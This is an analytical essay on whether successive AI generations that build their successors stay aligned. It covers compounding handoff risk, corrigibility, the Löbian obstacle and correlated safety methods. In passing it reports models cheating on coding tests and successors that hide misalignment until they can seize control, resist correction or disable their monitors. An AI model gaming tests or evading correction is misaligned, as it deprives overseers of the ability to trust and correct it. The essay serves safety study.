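Some failures build up gradually. If each generation is slightly more willing than the last to leave bad news out of its reports, a developer who compares each model only with its immediate predecessor may find nothing worrying, even as the changes add up to a large drift. To see how far behaviour had moved, the developer would have to compare a much later system with A, or with what people originally asked for.

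A sudden break is a large change at a single handoff. For example, B might be the first model capable of gradient hacking, or influencing its own training to keep its goals. Bowkis and colleagues point out that every safety result that had assumed this was impossible would then fail at once. Conitzer considers a more radical break, in which an AI comes to understand the world in a way that people cannot follow. Asking people for guidance would then be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey, when the dog has useful opinions only about simpler matters, such as dinner.

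Checks on drift do little against such a break. Even after a long record of small changes, a new ability can alter how the system behaves without warning, and the new system may still pass the old tests easily.

A failure may be reversible. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes preparing for the possibility that developers build a misaligned model, and compares the safeguards to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The developers would try to catch the misalignment and correct it, even if they had not solved alignment in general. A badly misaligned B would be a setback rather than a catastrophic handoff if someone noticed in time and could still retrain it or shut it down.

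To repair a failed system, people need something trustworthy outside it: working tests, a way to stop B, and an earlier model or method to return to. The fault is much harder to repair if B has already trained C and now runs the tests, and it is permanent if B or its successors control enough of the world to prevent correction. Bowkis and colleagues stress this danger. Most sciences tolerate wrong ideas because later experiments expose them, as happened with the luminiferous aether, the medium physicists once thought carried light. In alignment, the experiment that exposes the error may be the deployment of a misaligned system.

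Conitzer mentions several safety failures in leading models over the past two years that he is not sure anyone had clearly anticipated. People could study them afterwards, so they are evidence that developers can learn from mistakes, but also that developers discover some problems only after building the system. Relying on such discoveries is a poor method when even one mistake would be unsafe.

### Whether successors correct inherited errors

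Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the best-known reason to expect errors to shrink from one generation to the next. His 2017 essay *Corrigibility* calls an AI corrigible if it helps people find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in effective control. An ordinary agent usually prefers successors that share its own preferences, so any distortion in those preferences persists or gets worse. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share its overseer's preferences. It may know those preferences only roughly, but it knows that the overseer would like the approximation to improve.

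Christiano compares a chain of corrigible systems to a walk along the bottom of a ravine. A small step to one side leads back towards the middle, while on a balance beam it would cause a fall. Developers only need to get close enough that the system wants the remaining errors fixed.

A simple model shows how much this claim would achieve. It is only an illustration and does not come from Christiano. Let eₙ be the gap between what generation n pursues and what people want. At each handoff a share c of the existing gap passes to the successor, and new mistakes add at most an amount d:

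eₙ₊₁ ≤ c × eₙ + d.

Suppose the first system has no error. If c is 1, so that errors pass on unchanged, the gap can reach 100d after 100 handoffs. If each generation removes half of the error it inherits, c is 0.5 and the gap never exceeds 2d. If each generation enlarges the inherited error by a tenth, c is 1.1 and the gap can reach about 1,160d after 50 handoffs. Christiano claims that c stays below 1 for corrigible systems. The worry in Anthropic's June essay, that rare faults could compound as models build their successors, corresponds to a c above 1.

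No one has measured c for real AI generations, and it could vary from one generation to the next. Christiano limits the claim to drift too small to disrupt corrigibility. He accepts that some small changes to a mind would move it out of the ravine, and that corrigibility acquired through training could fail in unfamiliar situations. He described his argument as "not at all formal".

It also matters why an AI is corrigible. Christiano's hopes rest on agents that act on their overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference to be able to correct them. If an agent accepts correction only because it shares people's long-term values, its corrigibility is much more fragile, since a slight difference in values would give it a reason to resist. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) argues that many partly learned goals give an AI an incentive to avoid further changes to its goals, so a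 half-trained system may defend its errors instead of helping to remove them. The paper proposes a method for constructing corrigible versions of nearly any goal, but it also suggests that developers should not count on self-correction arising without deliberate effort.

Yudkowsky objects that an AI that seemed corrigible while it was less capable than people might behave very differently once a more intelligent version reconsidered that principle. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the system reasons, so it would not be a separate rule that the system could later reconsider. This is one of the main disagreements behind the induction step. Good behaviour by current models cannot settle it, because both men expect that an AI below human level could look corrigible.

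### Better researchers against harder problems

Besides self-correcting their goals, AIs might make their successors safer by being better researchers than people. joshc imagines running the equivalent of 10,000 outstanding and trustworthy researchers at ten times human speed, which could produce more alignment research in months than the field has produced so far. These AIs might also find it easier than people do to interpret another AI's inner workings.

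Some of this has begun. In August 2026 Anthropic described automated alignment researchers, built with Claude Opus 4.8, that each work on one alignment failure. Each agent searches the literature, proposes a method, trains a model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and tries to improve the model's scores on safety benchmarks over many rounds. Anthropic considers this work comparatively safe to automate because a benchmark, rather than a fallible human judge, measures whether a fix works. That is a good reason, but it limits what the example can show about aligning B, because one of the hardest parts of that task is deciding whether the benchmark measures the right thing.

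Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research. Some aims to raise a clear metric, and some resembles normal science, where experiments can test a hypothesis. The third kind, conceptual research, depends mostly on thinking, and people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement on it. He is optimistic about automating the experimental parts of alignment research and hopes that they will help with the conceptual part. More researchers will help most where someone can tell good work from bad.

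Experience is also somewhat encouraging. In January 2026 Leike wrote, in *Alignment is not solved*, that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". He recalled that early models trained heavily by reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards) had shown worrying behaviour, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7's frequent cheating on coding tests. But progress on visible faults does not show that hidden faults are declining too. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7, given impossible coding tasks, still tried to cheat 45% of the time by default.

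The alignment problem also changes with each generation. More capable systems produce work that is harder to evaluate, and they have more ways to misbehave. Bowkis and colleagues think aligning a superintelligence may eventually depend on arguments that no human can follow. A method that stops one model from inventing facts may do little to stop a later model from concealing facts it knows. If the problems are this different, A's success in aligning B is weaker evidence that B can align C.

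Ten thousand copies of A would not provide ten thousand independent opinions, because they have the same weights and training and are likely to share many of the same blind spots. If B comes from similar data and methods, the copies checking it may share its blind spots too. The copies would catch careless mistakes by reviewing one another's work, but they could all miss the same error. Models from other companies would help somewhat, though they too may have learned from similar data and from people with similar biases.

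Speed makes all this harder to manage. Carlsmith fears that AI may greatly accelerate capabilities research while safety work still depends on slow, scarce human labour. If people automate the safety work too, they may lose the ability to supervise it. Conitzer points to judges who must decide on bail after an opaque program has labelled someone "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple system on a familiar question, people will find it very hard to overrule a superhuman AI that vouches for its successor. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that AI companies nonetheless expect to hand safety work to AI because they fear humans could not keep up.

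joshc accepts that time could run short, especially if the research consists of steps that must follow one another. He suggests that AI systems could help to arrange a brief pause, since a year of automated work might equal more than ten years of human work. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the safety of the chain depend on companies and governments agreeing to wait.

### Why small steps do not guarantee a safe chain

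Whether the steps between generations are small depends on how capability is measured. If successive systems can handle tasks that take one, two, four and eight months, each handles tasks twice as long as the last, but the difference grows from one month to four. Nobody knows which measure better tracks how hard it is to supervise a successor.

Even if every step really is small, the hundredth generation can still be far from A in its aims. B can be very close to A, and C very close to B, but the differences can add up, as in the case above where errors pass on unchanged. The total stays small only if something corrects the later systems back toward A's aims.

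A small gain in ability can also have a large effect. B may be slightly too weak to disable the system that monitors it, while C is just capable enough. Their scores on most tests might be almost identical, but B's good behaviour is weak evidence of what C will do with an option B never had. joshc replies that there is no extreme shift, because the labour available for oversight grows along with capability. The extra labour would help if it could find the new danger before C could exploit it, but not if all the overseers had overlooked the same thing.

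An induction also requires every aligned AI to align its successor, but the evidence for the hopeful argument supports only the weaker claim that an aligned AI will probably do so. How likely the fiftieth generation is to be aligned depends on how high that probability is and whether it rises or falls over successive generations.

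## How small failure probabilities compound over many handoffs

If an aligned AI might fail to align its successor, the chance that every handoff succeeds shrinks as the chain grows. In issue 455 of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI* (May 2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic imagines an alignment technique that is 99.9% accurate. Its accuracy drops to 95.12% after 50 generations and 60.5% after 500 (the exact value rounds to 60.6%). Clark concludes that things can go wrong quite quickly unless a technique is "100% accurate" and there is a theoretical basis for expecting it to stay accurate with smarter systems.

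The calculation multiplies 0.999 by itself, once for each generation. Clark gives it a few lines in a long essay and does not say what he means by accuracy, so it is unclear whether 60.6% is the probability of anything.

### What "accuracy" has to mean

Suppose a good answer is one that matches what people intended. If each generation of models spoils 0.1% of the remaining good answers and nobody fixes any, about 39% of answers are bad after 500 generations. That would be a very poor model, but it would not mean a 39% chance of catastrophe, and its makers would presumably have noticed the problem hundreds of generations earlier.

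Accuracy might instead mean that each generation keeps 99.9% of its predecessor's values. The 500th generation would then keep about 61% of the original values. That figure isn't a probability of failure either, because the risk depends on which values are lost. Losing 1% could be fatal if that 1% included the willingness to be switched off, while losing a third might be harmless if those values concerned prose style.

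The 60.6% figure is a survival probability only if 99.9% is the chance that a handoff does not lead to catastrophe, given that all earlier handoffs were sound. A handoff fails in this sense only if B is misaligned, people fail to correct it in time, and it goes on to do irreversible harm. If B has a 2% chance of being misaligned, half of such cases escape correction, and one in ten of those ends in catastrophe, the failure probability is 2% × 50% × 10% = 0.1%. A technique that produced an aligned successor only 98% of the time could therefore fit Clark's figures, and one that did so 99.9% of the time could give a survival probability considerably higher than 60.6%.

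### The survival formula

Let pᵢ be the failure probability of handoff i, given that every earlier handoff was sound. To get through two handoffs, the chain must survive the first, which has probability 1 − p₁, and then the second, which has probability 1 − p₂. The chance of surviving both is the product of the two. Each further handoff adds a factor, so the probability of surviving n handoffs is

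Sₙ = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

The formula holds even if the handoffs influence one another, because each pᵢ is conditional on the earlier handoffs having succeeded. Independence matters when someone uses the same probability for every handoff, as Clark does. At a constant failure probability of 0.1% per handoff, the probability of survival falls below one half after 693 handoffs.

The sum of the risks gives a quick estimate of the product:

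1 − (p₁ + … + pₙ) ≤ Sₙ ≤ e^−(p₁ + … + pₙ).

The left side holds because the chance that at least one of several accidents happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. The right side holds because 1 − p is never greater than e^−p. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves the same upper bound for a chain of reasoning steps with equal, independent error rates. In Clark's example the risks sum to 500 × 0.1% = 50%, so the chance of survival must lie between 50% and 60.7%. The true value is just below the upper limit.

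### When an endless chain can be safe

If the handoffs never stop and every pᵢ is below 1, the chance of surviving them all is above zero exactly when the sum of the pᵢ is finite.

Both halves of this condition follow from the bounds above. If the sum grows without limit, e^−(sum) shrinks to zero, and so does the chance of survival. If the sum is finite, then after some handoff the remaining risks add up to less than one half, so the chance of surviving all the rest is more than one half. The chain also has a positive chance of surviving each of the finitely many earlier handoffs, so its chance of surviving them all is positive.

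The risk therefore has to fall fast enough, not just fall over time. The following table compares four invented patterns of risk.

| Risk at handoff i | Sum of all risks | Survival after 50 handoffs | After 500 | After 1 million | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.1% | infinite | 95.1% | 60.6% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 1%, halved each time | 2% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| 1% divided by i² | 1.6% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
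| 1% divided by i | infinite | 95.6% | 93.4% | 86.6% | 0 |

When the risk halves at each handoff, or falls with the square of i, nearly all of the danger comes in the first few handoffs. Either pattern is largely compatible with the one-transition view, since a chain that gets through its first ten handoffs is almost certain to last. Both patterns start with a risk of 1%, ten times Clark's figure, but over many handoffs they are far safer than a constant risk of 0.1%.

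If the risk at handoff i is 1% divided by i, it falls steadily towards zero, yet the chain is certain to fail eventually because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit. The sum grows so slowly that the chain still has an 86.6% chance of surviving a million handoffs, and that chance doesn't drop below one half until roughly 7 × 10²⁹ handoffs. At one handoff per second, that would take about 1.6 trillion times the present age of the universe.

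A chain that is certain to fail eventually can therefore carry very little risk over any realistic number of handoffs. Conversely, a finite sum of failure probabilities guarantees only that the chance of survival is above zero. If each of the first 20 handoffs carries a 10% risk and all later ones carry none, the sum is finite, but the chance of survival is only about 12%. The chance of surviving 50 or 500 handoffs depends on how large the sum has become by then.

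Clark's demand for a technique that is "100% accurate" is therefore too strong, even for an endless chain, because no single handoff's risk has to be zero. He also asks for a theoretical reason to expect the technique to stay accurate as systems get smarter. That is much closer to what an endless chain requires, since no finite record of successes can show how fast the risk will fall afterward. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* lists how well goals and constraints are preserved over longer sequences of updates as an open question.

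The risk per handoff could also rise, and even slow growth adds up. If the risk starts at 0.1% and grows by 1% of its current value at each handoff, the chance of getting through 200 handoffs without a failure is about 53%, compared with 82% if the risk stays at 0.1%. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) found that a loss of safety can build up over rounds of self-training, starting from a model that seemed safe, which is some reason to take rising risk seriously.

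### Uncertainty that all the handoffs share

Clark's calculation treats 0.1% as a known rate, like the failure rate of a well-tested machine part. Nobody knows the failure rate for handoffs, and much of the uncertainty is about questions that affect every handoff at once, such as whether a company's basic approach to alignment works on systems smarter than people.

Suppose there is an even chance that the approach works perfectly, so that p is 0 at every handoff, or that it is slightly flawed, so that p is 0.2% at every handoff. The average is 0.1%, as in Clark's example. Survival after 500 handoffs is

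0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 68%,

compared with 61% at a known 0.1%. However long the chain grows, survival never falls below 50%.

The difference arises because each sound handoff is slight evidence that the approach works. After 500 sound handoffs, the chance that the approach is flawed has dropped from 50% to about 27%, and the risk at the next handoff from 0.1% to about 0.054%. The survival formula still applies, but the pᵢ now fall fast enough for their sum to be finite, even though no one has made any system safer.

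How much this matters depends on how the uncertainty is spread. Suppose there is a 1% chance that every handoff carries a 10% risk, and a 99% chance that none carries any. The first handoff again has a risk of 0.1%, but the chance of surviving 500 handoffs is 99%. In his analysis of two rival developers who must each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, Conitzer considers the extreme case in which either every such process ends humanity or none does. A second developer then adds no risk, whereas in his other model the two risks add up. He thinks the truth probably lies somewhere in between. Conitzer doesn't apply the extreme case to successive handoffs, but if it held for them, a first-step risk of 0.1% would mean a 99.9% chance of surviving any number of them.

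The more the handoffs share a single cause of failure, the more the outcome depends on that cause alone, and the first few handoffs largely show whether it will lead to failure. This considerably strengthens the one-transition view. The compounding argument is strongest when each generation brings a new and unrelated way to fail.

The 50% floor, though, exists only because the example gives an even chance to a risk of exactly zero. If p could equally well be anything between 0 and 0.2%, the average is still 0.1%, but the chance of survival is 63% after 500 handoffs and 10% after 5,000. That 10% is much better than the 0.7% that a constant p of 0.1% gives, but it keeps falling towards zero with further handoffs. Someone who relies on the floor is claiming that there is a good chance of a method that works for every successor, and needs to defend that claim directly.

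What developers learn from safe handoffs can also mislead them. Conitzer compares the two developers to tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, one candle will burn the whole house down. The tenants have always used tiny candles that gave off little heat, but the shops now sell only very large ones. Conitzer uses the example to explain how people could slide into a dangerous habit, but it also applies to evidence. Years of safely burning tiny candles are weak evidence that large ones are safe, just as fifty safe handoffs between modest systems may be weak evidence that a handoff to a superintelligence would be safe.

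Some failures may also stay hidden. If a misaligned B behaves well until it or a descendant has the chance to seize control, the handoff to B has failed without anyone noticing, and the later generations that cause no visible trouble look like successes. The calculation above lowers the risk with each sound handoff only because it assumes that a failed one would be obvious.

### Safety methods that fail together

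Shared causes of failure have the opposite effect within a single handoff. Developers usually combine several safety methods, hoping one will catch what another misses. A successor is dangerous only if all of them fail, so the methods protect much less if they tend to fail together.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten methods that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten methods fail together once in 10 billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so using ten methods is no safer than using one.

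Even a small chance of a shared failure can undo most of the protection from using ten methods. Suppose there is a 1% chance of some condition that defeats all ten, and that they are otherwise independent. The chance of joint failure is then about 1%, which is 100 million times what it would be if the methods were fully independent. If the condition can arise afresh at each handoff, the chance of getting through 100 handoffs without a joint failure is about 37%. If it is a permanent fact about the methods, true for every generation or for none, that chance is about 99%. Correlation between methods therefore raises the risk at each handoff, but correlation between handoffs reduces how much that risk compounds.

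Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail, to see how much the techniques' failure conditions overlap in practice. The overlap is almost complete among the cheap techniques that fit easily into current training, which are training on human ratings, training on ratings by another AI, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. The last two can both break down if capability jumps sharply from one generation to the next, since the older system may be too weak to give good feedback. In a chain of successors, the same large jump could therefore disable both methods during the handoff where they are most needed.

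Six of the seven techniques also depend on training for good behaviour carrying over safely to new situations. The exception is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't act, which companies may find too limited to compete. Dung and Mai are more hopeful about combining debate, in which AIs argue opposing sides before a judge, with methods that alter a model's internal representations, because the two have largely different weaknesses. They describe their analysis as exploratory. It is based on argument, not measurements of how often the techniques fail together, so it supports the claim that failures overlap but can't provide a value for pᵢ.

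Checking the methods in pairs would not rule out a common weakness. Bowkis and colleagues note that groups of research results can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. They suggest using a technique from safety engineering to map these dependencies.

### What repair changes

The figures so far treat every failed handoff as final, but people may notice that B is misaligned and fix it. If a handoff goes wrong with probability f, and people cannot repair a share u of the failures, then

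p = f × u.

If 1% of handoffs go wrong and 10% of those are beyond repair, p is 0.1%. Over 500 handoffs, repair raises the chance of survival from 0.7% to 60.6%, but after 5,000 handoffs it is back down to 0.7%. Fixing nine failures in ten lets the chain run about ten times as long at the same total risk. If the chain never ends, the sum of the risks is still infinite unless f × u falls quickly enough from one generation to the next.

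Repair also takes time, during which a flawed system may be building its successor. Suppose that in each generation after a flaw appears, there is a 45% chance that people find and repair it and a 5% chance that it becomes irreversible; otherwise it passes to the next generation. One flaw in ten then eventually becomes irreversible, as before, and if flaws appear at 1% of handoffs, the chance of surviving 500 handoffs is about 61%. If only the chance of repair changes, falling to 15% per generation, one flaw in four becomes irreversible and the chance of survival drops to about 30%.

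There are reasons to expect slower repair as systems improve. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates that 10,000 automated researchers would produce about a trillion tokens (word fragments) every day. A thousand people reading full-time could cover roughly 100 million words a day, or about one ten-thousandth of that output. He expects growth in computing power alone to reduce this share to about one millionth by 2030. He also expects people to check less carefully once the first few rounds have gone well. A long run of good handoffs might therefore raise the actual risk while leading people to lower their estimates of it.

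Lermen is most concerned about an "unrecoverable alignment failure", in which a system far more capable than people resists correction and prevents its own replacement. In the terms used here, u would approach 100%, and p would approach f. He does not estimate how likely such a failure is.

Experiments on ordinary AI agents suggest that noticing a fault is quite different from removing it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, evidence against the error had appeared before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In 31% of the runs, something flagged a problem but no response removed the fault. Restoring an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs, because the fault often lay in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again. Similarly, returning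 from B to A does little good if the flaw is in the method A will use to build the next B.

These figures are not estimates of u, because Wang and colleagues looked only at failed runs, and successful repairs would mostly have occurred in runs that didn't fail. Another limitation is that an AI model did the annotation. Even so, it is striking how often the failed runs contained the evidence but lacked a response to it.

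*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a chain of generations. Language models repeatedly edited small programs that check whether an action is authorised, and later versions built on earlier ones. The models were asked to make the programs more efficient or easier to maintain while keeping them correct. A program could save work by storing an earlier permission instead of checking it again. The researchers then changed the rules so that someone higher up could withdraw a permission without the program's stored copy being updated.

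In one part of the study, 22 of 48 program histories kept an unsafe version in use, though in all 22 cases the archive contained a correct earlier version. The selection procedure still used scores from before the change. After the researchers updated the scores, no unsafe version remained in use on the original tests, but 3 of the 48 histories still ended with one on a separate set of tests. Another common rule, which keeps the current program when all proposed replacements fail, left known failures running. In the matched comparison, a rule that reverted to the correct original restored safety every time.

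This is fairly good news about repair, because an easy change to the rules removed most of the lasting failures. It is less encouraging about whether failures are independent, because all 22 unsafe histories involved the same editing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a single change in the rules exposed them together. Zhang and colleagues could also test whether their small programs were correct, and they knew the original version was sound, while a developer facing a flawed superintelligence might have neither advantage.

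### Whether to multiply at all

One objection to multiplying the risks of each handoff is that it gives a false air of precision, and that it is better to estimate the total risk directly. The objection has force because the result is so sensitive to the assumed risk. Over 500 handoffs, a constant risk of 0.01% per handoff gives a 95% chance of survival, 0.1% gives 61%, and 1% gives less than 1%. Few people can tell by intuition whether the risk of a handoff is closer to one in a thousand or one in ten thousand, yet their conclusion about the fate of humanity may depend on it.

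The division into steps is also partly arbitrary. Counting minor releases as generations could turn 50 handoffs into 500, and keeping the same 0.1% failure risk for each would reduce the chance of survival from 95% to 61%, even though nothing real had changed. Splitting a process into enough stages and assigning a small risk to each can make almost any good outcome look unlikely. Estimating the total risk first avoids this, because the risk per handoff then depends on how many handoffs are counted. If the total is 20%, the average risk per handoff is about 1.1% over 20 handoffs and 0.22% over 100.

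But the direct estimate is a guess too, and people often forget to allow for all the things that must go right. If someone puts the total risk at about 5% and the risk of each of 500 handoffs at at least 0.1%, both estimates can't be right unless the handoffs largely share their risk. Making both estimates exposes the conflict. The step-by-step version also shows when the danger falls. A total risk of 20% that comes mostly from the next handoff calls for different preparations from one spread over the next hundred, where people have time to improve their methods. A company deciding whether to deploy B also needs an estimate of the risk from that step alone, which the total doesn't provide.

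Measurements do not yet establish how small pᵢ is. *SAHOO* (2026), which tests safeguards for self-improving AI, reports no violations of its constraints on 126 coding and mathematics tasks, each with up to 20 cycles of improvement. Even if all 2,520 possible cycles counted as independent trials, a violation rate of 0.12%, slightly higher than Clark's, would still produce no violations one time in twenty. Cycles on the same task are surely not independent, and if each task counts as one trial instead, the corresponding rate is about 2.3%. The same study recorded 170 violations on 63 truthfulness tasks. None was anything like a catastrophe, so such counts are only loosely related to pᵢ.

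*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) lists two goals for future research, better methods for estimating very unlikely risks and a forecaster that would learn from past generations to predict the failures of the next. Until such methods exist, estimates of pᵢ will rest largely on judgement. Showing by trials alone that a handoff fails less than once in 10,000 times would take about 30,000 comparable trials without a failure, and no developer will ever observe that many handoffs. Confidence at that level would have to rest partly on an argument for why one system can trust the next.

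## What theory says about trusting a more capable successor

An argument for trusting B cannot depend on A foreseeing what B will do. If A could predict each of B's decisions, it could make them itself and would have little need of B. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares (2015) study how A can instead reason about B's behaviour only in general terms. The name refers to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who doubted that people could foresee what minds smarter than their own would do.

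A person who plays a much stronger chess program can be sure of losing without being able to predict the program's next move. This confidence comes from knowing that the program is designed to win and searches positions far better than people do. An AI system A would need similar knowledge of its more capable successor B, but B's aims are in doubt, unlike the chess program's.

The usual theory of rational choice is little help here. In it, an agent lists its options, estimates how good and how likely each outcome would be, and takes the option with the highest expected utility. When one option is to build B, the estimate depends on what B would do in every situation that might arise, and the theory assumes that the agent can work this out. MIRI's *New report* (2015) uses "Vingean principle" for the requirement that an agent reason about smarter successors abstractly, and notes that expected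 utility maximisation fails to reflect it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the wider problem that traditional models treat the agent as cleanly separate from its environment and able to represent all of it. An AI that builds its successor is part of the world it is reasoning about, and its model of that world has to fit inside the AI.

### An agent that acts only on proof

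*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (Yudkowsky, 2013) introduces a paper in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff study the problem using a much simpler kind of agent, which acts only when it has a mathematical proof that the action serves its goal. A "tiling" agent approves the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

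Let T be a formal system (a set of axioms and rules of proof), and let G be the goal, for example that no program ever leaves the company's computers. An AI called A takes an action b only if T proves that b leads to G, written b → G. A is considering whether to switch on another AI, B, which is faster and finds longer proofs but follows the same rule with the same T. Switching B on is an action, so A needs a proof in T that G will hold if B runs.

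A doesn't know which actions B will choose. It knows only that B will have a proof in T for each of them. To conclude that B's actions are safe, A must therefore establish that whatever T proves about them is true. If □φ means "T proves φ", A needs T to prove

□(b → G) → (b → G)

for every action b that B might take. This looks harmless, since anyone who relies on T presumably believes that T doesn't prove falsehoods.

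A theorem that the mathematician Martin Löb published in 1955 stands in the way. It applies to any formal system that includes basic arithmetic. In words, if T proves that "φ is true if T proves it", then T already proves φ. In symbols:

if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ,

where T ⊢ φ again means that T proves φ, this time as a statement made about T from outside.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and let T′ be T with the added assumption that φ is false. Then T′ proves that T does not prove φ. Since T′ is inconsistent exactly when T proves φ, T′ has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, T′ must be inconsistent, so T proves φ.

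T can therefore prove that a statement is true if T proves it only when T can already prove the statement itself. If T could prove this conditional for every statement, it could do so for 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove that 0 = 1. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle. It prevents A from approving B, even though B is exactly as careful as A and T may be perfectly reliable.

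A could still check any particular proof B showed it. But if A had to check every proof before B acted, B could only do things that A could follow, and A would not really have handed over control.

### The chain of weaker systems

The simplest way round the obstacle is to give B a weaker system than A's. Start with a basic system T₀ and add the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true. The result, T₁, is stronger than T₀ and can vouch for it. Repeating the step gives

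Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ + {□ₙφ → φ, for every statement φ},

where □ₙφ means "Tₙ proves φ". Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this, because each system vouches only for the one below it. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, and so on:

T₃ → T₂ → T₁ → T₀.

The agent at the end cannot approve another successor of the same kind. Starting with T₁₀₀ would allow 100 handoffs, and starting with T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ would allow a million, so the limit need not be tight in practice. The difference between T₁₀₀ and T₉₉ may also never matter for ordinary engineering questions. But B must be able to justify less than A could, even though B ought to be better at judging successors, and the length of the chain is fixed before it begins.

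Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that agents can avoid the obstacle in some settings, and they extended their formal system to deterministic environments that the agent only partly knows. They described their extension to probabilities and expected utility as "very crude". They left open what basic rule an agent that reasons with probabilities should use to judge changes to itself.

### Why anyone would ask for proof

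Yudkowsky accepted that a realistic AI would work very differently from what the paper described. He wanted something like proof because he thought no modification should add a significant "conditionally independent" chance of catastrophe. Such chances compound over successive modifications, and statistical testing leaves one each time. With proofs, if the axioms are true, the thousandth is as reliable as the first.

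For example, suppose that A and its descendants make a million modifications, and people want the total risk to stay below 1%. Each modification can then carry a risk of at most about one in 100 million. Establishing a rate that low by testing alone would take roughly 300 million comparable trials without a failure. Suppose instead that every modification comes with a proof, and that the only doubt is a 1% chance that the axioms misdescribe the machine. The chance of survival is then 99%, whether there are ten modifications or a million, because they all share that one risk instead of each adding its own.

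Proof works only for a property that someone can state exactly. "No program leaves these computers" is already hard to define, and nobody knows how to write "B pursues what its developers intend" as a formula. If people chose the wrong G, each generation would pass the error on unchanged. Proof also assumes that the hardware runs the program as written, so Yudkowsky limited his argument to certain kinds of modification, at certain stages of development, inside the highly predictable environment of a computer chip.

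One commenter on Yudkowsky's post doubted that the research was worth doing. The commenter argued that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of a self-improving AI, including the Chinese economy and a chess program that adjusts its own strategy, so work on any one of them would very probably be irrelevant. The commenter suggested that it might be better to wait until people know what advanced AI looks like. Yudkowsky replied that research on a hard question has to start with some formal attempt, because only then can people state precisely what the attempt fails to do. He compared the paper to a description of a perfect chess player with unlimited computing power. Such a description is a long way from Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion, but he said that someone who couldn't give it would be confused about chess.

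The commenter's prediction has held up fairly well, since today's leading systems are trained neural networks that almost never use formal proof to justify what they do. Yudkowsky's reply still has some merit, because later researchers used the Löbian obstacle to say what a better theory would need.

### When an agent keeps its goals

One reason to expect an agent to preserve its goals is that a successor that shares them is more likely to achieve them. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turns this informal argument into theorems and shows where it fails.

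They compared three kinds of agent that can change their own goals, and concluded that this ability is harmless only for the third. For example, an agent might have the goal of winning at chess and be able to replace it with a goal that is always satisfied. The first kind evaluates the future by whatever goals it will have then, so it will make the change, because the new goal guarantees a perfect score. The second kind evaluates the future by its present goal but doesn't realise that changing its goal will change its later behaviour, so it may make the change by accident. The third kind also uses its present goal, but correctly anticipates how it would act after a change. It has no reason to make the change, because it would then stop trying to win.

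The result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the agent reasons perfectly and can work out the best course of action over its whole future, so the Vingean problem never arises. The second is that a modification matters only through the actions that follow from it, and nothing else in the world reacts to it. Both are far from the situation of an AI company building B.

"Harmless" here means only that the agent will not choose to abandon its present goals. If A were misaligned and reasoned in this way, it would preserve its misaligned goals just as carefully. The theorem also does not address the unintentional mistakes that an aligned A might make in building B.

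### Trust without proof

Agents that reason with probabilities need not run into the Löbian obstacle. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit this observation to Stuart Armstrong, who made it in 2013 but did not show that such agents would tile. The paper sets out to show that they would. In its terms, one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other agent.

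Demski and colleagues study agents that use updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. In one version, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, meaning its response to every possible situation. They prove that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its success depends on what it does and not on how it thinks, a condition they call fairness. The proof is very short, and they find it unsatisfying because the agent makes only one choice, so no agent is really trusting another.

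In the other version, the agent chooses its response to each situation separately. This is closer to one generation handing over to the next, but it creates a new danger. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If p is the chance that its other choice is red, red is worth $5p and green is worth $10(1 − p), so red is better whenever p is above two-thirds. The agent can therefore get stuck with $5 even though it makes each choice sensibly, which would give it a reason to modify itself into an agent that plans both choices together.

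Demski and colleagues therefore assume that such coordination problems don't arise. Their most realistic theorem also requires that:

- each self-modification changes the response to exactly one situation and cannot trigger further modifications;
- modifying a response is worth exactly as much as having had that response anyway;
- the agent knows the rule by which it will decide later, though not what it will decide;
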